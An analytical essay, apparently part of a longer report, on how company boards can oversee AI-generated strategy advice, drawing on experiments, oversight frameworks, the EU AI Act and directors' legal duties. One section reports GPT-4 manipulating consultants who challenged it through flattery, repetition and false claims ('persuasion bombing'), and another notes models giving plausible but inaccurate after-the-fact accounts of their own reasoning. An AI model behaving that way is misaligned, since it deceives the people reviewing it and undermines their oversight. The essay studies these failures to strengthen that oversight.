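### Options that never reach the board

A board can't study 12 plans in an afternoon, so someone has to shorten the list. If the filter keeps the best option with probability $k$, and the board picks that option with probability $s$ when it is on the list, the board chooses the best option with probability $ks$. If $k$ is 70% and $s$ is 80%, that probability is 56%. Raising $s$ to 100% would increase it only to 70%, while raising $k$ to 90% would increase it to 72% with no change in the board's judgement.

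In the invented chain, a language model might list 12 ways to respond to a discount rival and then select three for the paper. The nine it drops include leasing the small-town stores to someone else and cutting prices without converting anything. The directors can't override this selection if they don't know about it, and a review of their overrides wouldn't uncover it.

Asking a language model for the options it discarded helps, but if an analyst asks after the model has written the paper, it can produce a plausible list that has little to do with how it wrote the paper. It is more reliable to have the model write out the long list first, save that list, and make the selection as a separate step. The saved list still omits any options the model never generated, so managers should write down their own ideas before they see it.

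The experiments below measured how people change their minds after consulting an AI, but none tested a filter of this kind. In the first, executives had to predict only a single number.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an experiment with some 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025) sets out the design in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. The participants looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, whose chips run many AI systems, and each privately forecast what its share price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

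Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, and the discussion groups' second forecasts more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, and people in the discussion groups became less likely to. (Some of them may simply have copied a figure from ChatGPT.)

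Random assignment makes the $7.31 gap between the two revisions fairly convincing evidence that the two kinds of consultation pushed people in different directions. The accuracy result is far weaker because it depends on one share price in one month. Suppose both groups had started at an average of $130, an invented figure. If the price then fell to $125, the ChatGPT group's average would be off by $10.11 and the discussion groups' by $2.80. If it rose to $140, they would be off by $4.89 and $12.20, and the same behaviour would seem to favour consulting ChatGPT. Recruiting more executives would not fix this; the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many stocks and over many months.

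The design also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of working alone, because no group reconsidered its forecasts without either kind of help, and none had both.

Other research suggests that language models' optimism may extend beyond this one stock. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues asked language models to forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The models extended past trends too far, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, the models showed these biases even though they could explain them, and changing the prompt reduced the extrapolation only modestly.

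Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer extrapolation as one explanation for their result. They also suggest that ChatGPT's detailed answers impressed people, and that executives talking to peers held back for fear of looking naive. These explanations are all plausible, but the experiment didn't separate them. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data, so a current model with a search tool might give different advice.

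### Managers working with Aristotle

Strategic advice is usually an argument about what will work and why, which is harder to score than a price. Camuffo and colleagues built an AI system called Aristotle to help managers develop such arguments. In December 2024, they tested it on 976 managers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, who had an average of four years' managerial experience.

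All of them watched a three-minute video on how to state the cause-and-effect reasoning behind a strategy. They then wrote at least 250 words on how to build a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated its probability of success and rated their confidence in their reasoning from 1 to 7. In a second stage they revised the text and both ratings, in one of three randomly assigned conditions:

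- alone;
- with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window;
- with a reduced version of Aristotle, in which one GPT-4o assistant passed each question either to an assistant that proposed theories or to one that explained and coached.

Both chat windows were named Aristotle so that the label would not affect people's expectations. Two experts, who did not know who had used AI, rated every text before and after revision on a five-point scale.

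The table shows how much more scores changed for AI users than for people who worked alone. An asterisk marks results that meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Managers | AI | Own estimate of success (percentage points) | Confidence (1–7) | Expert-rated quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | GPT-4o | +1.7 | +0.21* | +0.26* |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3* | +0.23* | −0.03 |
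| 184 with ten or more years as managers | GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| 184 with ten or more years as managers | Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.39* | +0.42* |
| 113 with a PhD | GPT-4o | +4.7* | +0.12 | +0.55 |
| 113 with a PhD | Aristotle | +8.4* | −0.06 | +0.16 |

Both AI conditions raised confidence relative to working alone. Average confidence across the whole trial barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.26, so people who revised alone must have become slightly less sure of their reasoning. Much of the AI's effect may therefore have been to keep people from losing confidence as they reconsidered.

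For GPT-4o, the extra confidence was not obviously misplaced, since it raised the experts' estimates of the plans' chance of success by 6.2 percentage points, more than it raised the users' own. With Aristotle, people became more hopeful about plans that the experts considered no better. Even before revising, though, the managers gave their drafts a 63% chance on average, which seems very high for a start-up with that goal. Those who revised alone raised their estimates by another five points.

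(An abstract by Camuffo and colleagues in their university's repository states that neither kind of AI improved quality. This conflicts with the published results, which show the gain from GPT-4o.)

The subgroup results are exploratory. The published tables give 32 estimates of an AI effect for the two subgroups, covering two systems and eight outcomes. If neither system had any effect, one or two of the 32 would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance, but seven passed. That suggests some real effect, although the outcomes overlap and any single result could still be luck. Experienced managers' gain of 0.42 from Aristotle only just passes ($p = 0.046$). It exceeds their gain from GPT-4o by 0.22, which is about the standard error of either estimate, so the trial does not show that experienced managers should prefer Aristotle.

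Camuffo and colleagues write that experienced managers improved without inflated confidence, but their table shows this group's confidence rising by 0.39, more than in the full sample. Perhaps it rose because the managers' plans were better. A board still couldn't use a manager's confidence to tell a good plan from a bad one, because Aristotle raised confidence in the full sample without raising quality.

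People with the same tool may have got different results because they used it differently. In the chat records, experienced managers who used Aristotle tended to ask it to evaluate or refine their work. People with PhDs who used Aristotle more often handed over the whole task, and 64% of them asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. But these people chose how to use the system, so the records can't show that asking more questions would have helped them.

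The trial also used a questionnaire to measure automation bias and algorithm aversion on seven-point scales. Using GPT-4o increased automation bias by 0.37 points and reduced algorithm aversion by 0.34. Aristotle increased automation bias by 0.18 and had no clear effect on algorithm aversion. A company that tries to reduce its managers' distrust of AI by giving them a good experience with it may therefore also make them less careful.

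### What consultants did with GPT-4

Much of the research on professionals and AI advice goes back to a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Lakhani cited in the debate on AI and strategy. The working paper appeared when generative AI had been public for less than a year, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) have since published the study in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, but the model they tested, GPT-4, is long out of date.

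The experiment gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants. Besides the gain in quality that Lakhani mentioned, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that on tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those who didn't. On the task outside its abilities, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower among consultants who used it.

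Several of the same researchers then examined how 244 junior consultants used GPT-4. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the task was to recommend one of a fictional company's three brands for investment. The consultants received interview notes and business data and wrote a memo to the chief executive. The researchers scored each memo on whether its recommendation was correct and how persuasive it was. They also recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model, according to their own account in Fortune (2026).

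The researchers sorted the consultants into three groups. "Cyborgs", 60% of the total, worked with GPT-4 at every stage, sometimes accepting its suggestions and sometimes challenging them. "Centaurs", 14%, decided for themselves what they needed to know and asked the model narrow questions, such as how to calculate a compound growth rate. "Self-automators", 27%, handed over nearly the whole task. The centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. The cyborgs' memos were about as persuasive as the centaurs', but their recommendations were less often right. The self-automators' memos were the least persuasive.

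The cyborgs' memos are the most worrying for a chief executive because they were as convincing as the centaurs' but less reliable. A careful reader would have had trouble choosing between them on the writing alone. The results don't prove that working like a centaur makes people more accurate, because the consultants chose how they worked. Those who already knew the subject may have had better judgement and needed less help. Randomly assigning people to each style would show whether the style itself improves accuracy.

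Another study from the same group looked at what happened when consultants challenged the model. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers followed 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers during a similar brand exercise, and logged 4,339 prompts. (The 72 were probably part of the larger group, since Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, links the finding to 244 consultants.)

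When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically repeated its conclusion and added supporting statistics. After further questions, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies combined claims of credibility, further argument and friendly language. In some replies it apologised for an error but described it as minor, and in one it said the consultant had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

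The study doesn't support the broad conclusion of Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, that its finding compromises the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that its business case has a correct answer. If he is right about the case, a recommendation that the model kept under questioning may have been well founded. The finding also applies only to checks made inside the chat, whereas a reviewer can open the original accounts.

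Language models can be too quick to agree with the user, and a model that drops a sound recommendation at the first objection is no easier to check than one that repeats it. The reviewer learns little from either response about whether the recommendation was right. The useful part of a reply is anything the reviewer can verify elsewhere, such as a figure and the document it came from.

A much larger study suggests that the amount of information in these replies had the most influence. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes research with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which AI persuaded people mainly through the volume of information it gave them, even when some of it was false. Psychological tricks and personalisation mattered less. If the same holds in a boardroom, directors should worry more about how much information the AI gives them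 than about flattery.

### A procedure for the board paper

The evidence supports parts of a procedure for presenting AI advice, though no experiment has tested the whole of it. For the invented chain, which has nine directors, it would work as follows:

1. Before seeing any forecast, each director privately writes down an expected change in profit, a probability that the plan will pay off, and the main reason for both.
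2. The board paper presents several serious options, including doing nothing, and lists the discarded ones with a line on why each was dropped.
3. Someone who did not work on the plan prepares the case against it, outside the chat that helped to write it.
4. The directors discuss the options with each other, starting from their written estimates.
5. Each director records a final estimate and the reason for any change, and then the board votes.

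Anchoring is the main argument for recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The Nvidia experiment and the Aristotle trial don't test this step, because everyone in both recorded a judgement before getting help. The executives who consulted ChatGPT still moved their forecasts by $5.11, so writing down a forecast clearly doesn't make people immune to the advice. But it does preserve the first judgement, $j_0$, which is needed to measure that change. The directors should keep their first estimates private, since people who have announced a number may feel obliged to defend it.

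**Options and discards.** The case for this step rests on the arithmetic of filtering, since direct evidence is thin. Camuffo et al. (2025), in *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making*, registered a trial that compares people who may develop only one theory with people who may develop several, with and without AI help. That would test whether having more options improves a plan, though not whether people notice what a filter has removed. The chain can also give different directors the options in different orders, which costs almost nothing and stops one option from anchoring the whole board. (Some displays leave out the recommendation and show only the evidence for and against each option. The section on measuring oversight covers tests of that design.)

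The consultants' experience is a reason to look for the case against the plan outside the original chat. Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts elsewhere, ask for neutral, academic replies and use "judge agents", language models that criticise other models' output. The persuasion study did not test whether any of these work, and a judge agent may share the first model's preferences. A person who knows the stores is a better choice, perhaps with a language model as an assistant. The instructions should ask for the strongest case for rejecting the plan, because a general request for pros and cons hardly changed ChatGPT's favourite answers in the trendslop trials. The case against also needs a page limit, since the longer document may otherwise win, and the same fact-checking as the plan.

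**Discussion with peers.** The Nvidia experiment supports this step, though it covered only one stock in one month. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI advice with human discussion, but the discussion groups in their experiment had not consulted ChatGPT. Nine directors who have all read the same forecast may only confirm it to one another. The chair can reduce this risk by first calling on the directors whose original estimates were furthest from the model's.

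With both estimates on paper, the chain can calculate how much weight each director gave the forecast. Camuffo and colleagues likewise advise companies to track behavior, such as how often people revise a decision and where they look for information, because self-reports miss much of AI's influence. If directors distrust the model, the board could let them swap up to two of the 16 stores for a stated reason. Research on algorithm aversion suggests this would make them more willing to use the rest of the ranking.

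The costs in this table are invented, like the chain:

| Step | Cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement | 3 hours of directors' time | First estimates cluster around the model's figure, so someone probably saw it early |
| Show options and discards | 1 day of an analyst's time and a longer paper | All the options are versions of one plan, or all the discards are absurd |
| Prepare the case against | 3 days of an analyst's time | The objections would fit any retailer, or nobody has checked them |
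| Discuss with peers | 9 hours of directors' time | Estimates move towards the chair's although nobody has offered new information |
| Decide | 1.5 hours of directors' time | Every final estimate equals the model's, or nobody has moved at all, and the reasons are blank |

The procedure costs about $10,000 if a director's time costs $500 an hour and an analyst's costs $800 a day. That expense is justified if the procedure lowers the chance of a $10 million loss by a tenth of a percentage point, but it would not be justified for a decision as small as a daily milk order.

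The larger cost may come from the board rejecting a good plan. Suppose a sound plan is worth $30 million and a well-written case against it makes the board 1 percentage point more likely to reject it. The chain then loses an average of $300,000 per sound plan, 30 times the cost of the staff time.

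## Giving reviewers authority, knowledge and time

The procedure for the board paper works only if the directors can still refuse the plan when they see it, have the facts and time to judge it, and want to do so. Otherwise, their approval is not evidence that the plan is sound.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what makes oversight effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and conclude that the person doing it needs four things:

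- causal power, meaning that some action open to them would really change the outcome;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to see the risk and which action would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that they can choose that action and carry it through, which takes attention and a clear head;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

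Philosophers also usually require the first three before they hold someone morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The definition is somewhat circular, since it requires a reviewer to have "sufficient" knowledge, and knowledge is sufficient if it lets the reviewer reduce the risk. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results instead. A board can't judge the oversight of a single large decision that way, but it can check most of the four conditions before it votes.

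The conditions also limit the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override. Suppose the invented grocery chain's board has an 80% chance of receiving the fact that exposes a bad plan. Each of the next three steps also has an 80% chance if the one before it succeeds: a director takes in the fact, that director is willing to object, and the objection changes the plan. The detection rate is then $0.8^4$, or about 41%, even though each condition is usually met. Making one condition certain would raise the rate only to 51%, and the rate would be zero if any condition always failed.

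### How the conditions fail in a boardroom

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a reviewer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A board's power to reject a plan is a pseudo-option if management brings back the same plan under a new name after every rejection.

More often, reviewers can still reject a plan, but doing so has become expensive. By the time the invented chain's directors see the plan, the property team may have paid builders $3 million in deposits and told investors to expect a discount format. If the directors then vote no, the chain loses the $3 million and faces some embarrassment. The chain can avoid this by limiting what anyone may spend or announce before the vote.

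**Knowledge.** Gaube and colleagues distinguish having information available, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The board paper might omit the fact that all 12 earlier conversions were suburban, or bury it on page 140. A director might also read it without realising that the small-town forecasts apply a suburban pattern to places the data doesn't cover. Moving the fact to the first page would help directors notice it but not interpret it.

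A director can review the ranking without knowing how the software weighs rents against incomes. One page could state how many past cases the model learned from, which candidates fall outside their range, what the model predicts, and whether it predicted later years better than a simple rule. The analysts already have this information from their own checks. An explanation of how the model reached its answer may be less useful. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

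**Self-control** in a boardroom depends mainly on time and tiredness. If the chain's board gives the 40 stores half an hour at the end of a long day, it has 45 seconds per store.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and collected opinions, so they don't show which approach caught more errors.

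A board with half an hour to review 40 stores should first discuss the assumptions common to all of them. If the assumption about food prices is too optimistic, for example, reviewing only the six stores closest to breaking even would not reveal the error. The board could then spend the remaining time on those six.

**Intentions.** Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates, duties that may conflict. In the invented chain, the chief executive's bonus might depend on opening discount stores, and other directors might hesitate to upset the chair, who decides whether to renominate them. These pressures could weaken the review even if everyone is honest, so someone with no stake in the plan should lead the review.

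Holding people accountable for their decisions can encourage care, but it can also discourage overrides. Reviewers who must file a report whenever they reject an output may let a bad one pass. The rule suggested earlier, that the chain's directors should override the ranking of the 16 stores only for a stated reason, has this weakness. Requiring a written reason for approval as well would make both choices equally demanding.

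### Three layers of oversight

A board can't do all of this work itself. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In their medical example, a radiologist in the real-time layer corrects one patient's report before it does harm. In the systemic layer, a developer checks many cases for signs that the model is getting worse, and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts, and can demand retraining based on patients' reports.

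"Real-time" sounds odd for a board that meets once a month, but the layer consists of whoever can stop a single recommendation before it takes effect. In the invented chain the layers would look like this:

| Layer | Who | What they check | What they can do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Board | This plan, before it takes effect | Approve, change or reject it, or order a trial | Depends on what the paper includes |
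| Systemic | Analytics team | Data, tests and errors across all the model's forecasts | Correct the data; retrain or withdraw the model | Judges a model that it built |
| Compliance | Internal audit | Whether everyone followed the procedure, the law and the contracts | Report breaches and follow up the repairs | Reports to the board whose conduct it checks |

The layers are useful mostly because they can pass problems to one another. Suppose the property director notices that the population listed in the paper for one candidate store belongs to a different town with the same name. The board removes that store from the plan. The analytics team searches the rest of the file and finds two more such mix-ups, and internal audit asks why the earlier data check missed them. If the director had only struck out the one store, the other two errors would have stayed in the ranking.

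Adding overseers can also lead each to rely on the others. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found this risk where two people were both formally responsible for oversight. Each kind of problem should have one named person in the chain who must act on it by a set date.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms, and notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. In his reading of the evidence, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of a human check then makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and when the system fails, the person who was supposed to check it gets the blame.

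Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When critics objected, it said the algorithm was only a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the technology blamed careless work by the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the investigators had not chosen the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

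Green also thinks that better reviewers would not solve the whole problem. If a use of AI is unjust in itself, a reviewer who removes its errors only makes it harder to oppose. And if an organisation trusts an algorithm only with frequent overrides, Green says, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, because operators have caught automated errors in some settings. Green mentions one, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its screening tool's mistakes. The experiments described earlier also suggest that people add something when they are better than the AI at the task. Green's conclusion therefore seems too sweeping, but he is right that an organisation should have to show that its reviewers can do the job.

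Under the four conditions, a reviewer who lacks power or knowledge is not morally responsible for the outcome, though their employer may still blame them. A Detroit detective could be at fault for a careless investigation, but not for the purchase of a system that was usually wrong. People who lack power or knowledge seem to sense this. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash.

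*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, argues that human oversight remains a necessary safeguard, but that the Act's version rests on doubtful assumptions about people's judgement and knowledge, and about who in an institution is responsible.

Green doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised either. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and then get public approval. A company could copy this by having its board approve a model's use separately from any plan that depends on it. The invented chain's analytics team would have to show that the ranking passed its tests and that reviewers had found known errors in similar papers.

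The worry about scapegoats applies less to directors than to people lower in the organization. The overseers Green describes are relatively powerless, but a board can refuse to use the system at all. The regional manager who will watch software move advertising money between stores is in a weaker position. If the software wastes the budget, head office can blame the manager for not stepping in, although other people chose the software and decided how many stores one person would watch. A board's approval can also protect others from blame, since a chief executive whose plan fails can point out that nine directors voted for it.

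### Losing the practice that review requires

Gaube and colleagues consider taking over after an AI system fails to be the least demanding form of effective human oversight. Even this requires people who can still do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they may not be able to. Skills fade without use, so an operator who rarely controls a plant by hand becomes worse at it. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge added that the supervisors of her day had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have this training.

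Later evidence supports her. Gaube and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

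In the invented chain, the analysts and property managers who visited sites and built forecasts by hand have more skill to lose than the directors, because a board that has overseen 12 conversions never had much practice. Some of these analysts and managers would normally become the executives and directors of the 2040s. If the model does their forecasting from now on, the chain may not notice the lost skills until it needs someone to challenge the model.

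One remedy is to keep some of the work manual. An analyst could forecast 40 sites a year before seeing the model's figures. At half a day per site and $800 a day, this would cost $16,000 a year. Refits and ordinary openings suit this best because their results arrive soon enough to learn from. A few exercises should cover unusual cases, such as a town whose main employer has just closed, because routine cases are poor preparation for the ones that matter.

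Green takes up another of Bainbridge's ironies, that an organisation installs a system because it outperforms people and then asks the same people to check it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Green's claim is convincing when the reviewer has only the evidence that the model had. But a director can see that the training data included no small towns without being able to forecast sales better than the model.

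### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
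- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They may be the same people who use the system. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers the case of judges who rely on a decision support tool and also have to oversee it.

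Sterz and colleagues find most of their four conditions in this list, but little in it corresponds directly to the condition about intentions. They also point out that the list covers a system's output but not its input. An overseer could therefore interpret the chain's ranking correctly, as Article 14 requires, without learning that the data came only from suburbs.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, while the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. A provider might only add a warning to the manual. A regulator would often need to know the right answer to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the system, and one decision would not be enough to show a bias.

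### Which corporate systems count as high-risk

Most strategy tools fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its use is on a list that includes education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Forecasting sales, choosing takeover targets and ranking stores are not on the list. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so a possible $80 million loss to the invented chain's shareholders doesn't bring its store ranking under Article 14.

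Carrying out the strategy could bring in systems that the list does cover. If the chain operated in the EU:

| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Ranking the 40 stores for conversion | No |
| Filtering job applications for the new discount stores | Yes |
| Scoring individual employees to decide whom to dismiss | Yes |
| Assessing shoppers who apply for a store credit card | Yes |
| Assessing the credit of companies that supply the stores | No, because the entry covers only natural persons |

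The list exempts some systems with a narrow or preparatory role, but not systems that profile people. A company therefore has to check each tool it uses after the board's decision, and cannot rely on a single answer for the whole strategy.

As of October 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

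The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The rule may therefore still apply when a manager approves every score without looking.

### What company law expects of directors

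Company law does cover the decision to convert the stores. Courts usually give directors wide freedom, even when their decisions turn out badly, and look at how the directors made them. The rules below predate the current wave of AI, so applying them to AI advice takes some interpretation.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors lose much of this protection if they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. In the best-known case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation. The state's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Delaware has since let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

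Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. It describes the outside expert as a "person", so a language model probably doesn't qualify. The section is more likely to cover a forecast that the finance director has checked and presents as her own report. Even then, the court in *Van Gorkom* required "good faith, not blind, reliance", and a director who knows that the model has no small-town data would struggle to claim that they relied on its small-town forecasts in good faith.

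The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, and to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in their position. A director with greater expertise must meet a higher standard. The Act allows directors to take advice, but a director who adopts a model's ranking without thinking about it is hardly exercising independent judgement. In the *Barings* case, which followed the bank's collapse in 1995, an English court held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it, and must understand the business well enough to do so.

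German law protects a management board member who could reasonably believe that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. In its 2011 *ISION* ruling, the Federal Court of Justice set conditions for relying on expert legal advice. The board member must give the adviser a full account of the company's situation, choose someone independent and qualified, and check that the answer is plausible. If courts applied the same test to AI, it would be hard to show that a language model is independent and qualified. Board members could easily apply the plausibility check, for example by asking how 12 suburban conversions could support a forecast for a town of 5,000 people.

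## Reviewing AI advice while the strategy is carried out

A board votes once on a forecast that covers two or three years, but each month of carrying out the strategy brings figures the directors did not have when they voted. A rival may open nearby, or food prices may rise, so that conditions no longer match the model's training data. This distribution shift can begin after the analysts have finished checking for it. The strategy also changes the data the model receives, because a converted store has new prices and extra advertising. By the time the figures look bad, the people who could stop the plan have often staked money and reputation on it.

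### Why managers keep going

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing plan because one has already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw described an experiment in which some business students chose one division of a fictional company to receive research money, while others believed someone else had made the choice. Both groups then saw the results and divided a second budget. When the first choice had gone badly, the students who had made it gave that division more of the new money than the other students did.

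Continuing is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the first ten stores that the invented grocery chain converts each earn $100,000 a year less than before. Converting one back would cost most of another $2 million, so the chain may do better to keep all ten as they are. A manager who argues that the chain has come too far to turn back may therefore be right about those ten stores, but the cost of converting them back is no reason to convert ten more.

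### The assumption log

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework for oversight appeared earlier, describe monitoring as observation against benchmarks, such as performance thresholds that someone has defined beforehand. A board can define them in an assumption log, a list of what must be true for the recommendation to hold. Each assumption gets an indicator, a threshold and a named person who can pause the work. For the invented chain, part of the log might read:

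| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Who can pause the next wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in converted stores rise by 9% | Monthly sales against forecast | Running total of shortfalls above 4 (explained below) | Operations director |
| Gross margin stays near 21% | Monthly margin | Below 20% for three months | Finance director |
| A conversion costs $2 million | Builders' invoices | Average above $2.2 million over five stores | Finance director |
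| No rival discounter opens nearby | Planning applications | Any within a ten-minute drive of a store in the next wave | Property director |
| New sales don't come from the chain's other stores | Sales at its nearest unconverted stores | 3% below comparable stores elsewhere | Operations director |

The board should set the thresholds before the first store opens. Managers who set them later will have results to defend and will know which thresholds would let the plan continue. The planning applications are especially useful because they give a warning before any sales are lost.

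A pause should take effect as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold, and the board should have to vote to resume. Otherwise, the person who wants to stop must persuade everyone who wants to continue. The person with authority to pause also needs protection from blame for a false alarm.

The log should also record every override, with its date, its author, the original recommendation and the reason. Overrides include decisions to carry on after an alarm or to relax a threshold. Suppose sales set off the alarm in month six, and the chief executive wants to continue because roadworks have blocked access to two stores. The record should state that explanation and claims that would test it, for instance that the other eight stores are on forecast, which an analyst can check the same afternoon, and that the two will recover within two months of the road reopening.

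### Committing in stages

The invented chain would choose the first of its four waves of ten from the 16 candidates outside small towns while it runs the two-store trial in the small towns. Stages are useful only if the results of one can change the next.

To simplify, suppose the format either works everywhere, and each conversion gains $1.5 million after costs, or fails everywhere, and each loses the full $2 million. The board can convert all 40 stores at once, or convert ten and review the results before converting the other 30. A firm review stops a failing format 80% of the time. A reluctant one, run by people who don't want to stop, does so 40% of the time. Both wrongly stop a sound format 10% of the time. The average results, in millions of dollars, are:

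| Chance that the format works | All 40 at once | Ten first, firm review | Ten first, reluctant review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10.0 | +11.8 | −0.3 |
| 90% | +46.0 | +46.8 | +44.4 |

When the odds are even, a firm review makes a losing plan profitable, but reluctance to stop eliminates all of that profit. Stages are worth very little when the board has good reason to be 90% sure. The table leaves out the cost of delay, such as a rival taking the best sites, which could easily exceed the $800,000 advantage in the second row.

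The first wave also has to run long enough for the chain to learn from it before the second begins. If builders start on wave two a month after wave one opens, the chain will have spread out its spending but learned almost nothing.

### Detecting a small, steady shortfall

Monthly sales go up and down for many reasons, so a manager can explain away almost any single bad month. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up over time. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula for upward shifts. With $x_n$ as the shortfall in month $n$, measured in standard deviations, it becomes

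$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + x_n - k)$$

The running total $C$ starts at zero. Each month the test subtracts an allowance, $k$, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and the alarm sounds when $C$ exceeds a limit $h$. The best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shortfall of one standard deviation.

Suppose the model forecasts 9% sales growth for the invented chain's first wave, and the monthly average for the ten stores normally varies around a correct forecast with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, the first six months look like this:

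| Month | Sales growth | Shortfall (standard deviations) | Shortfall minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
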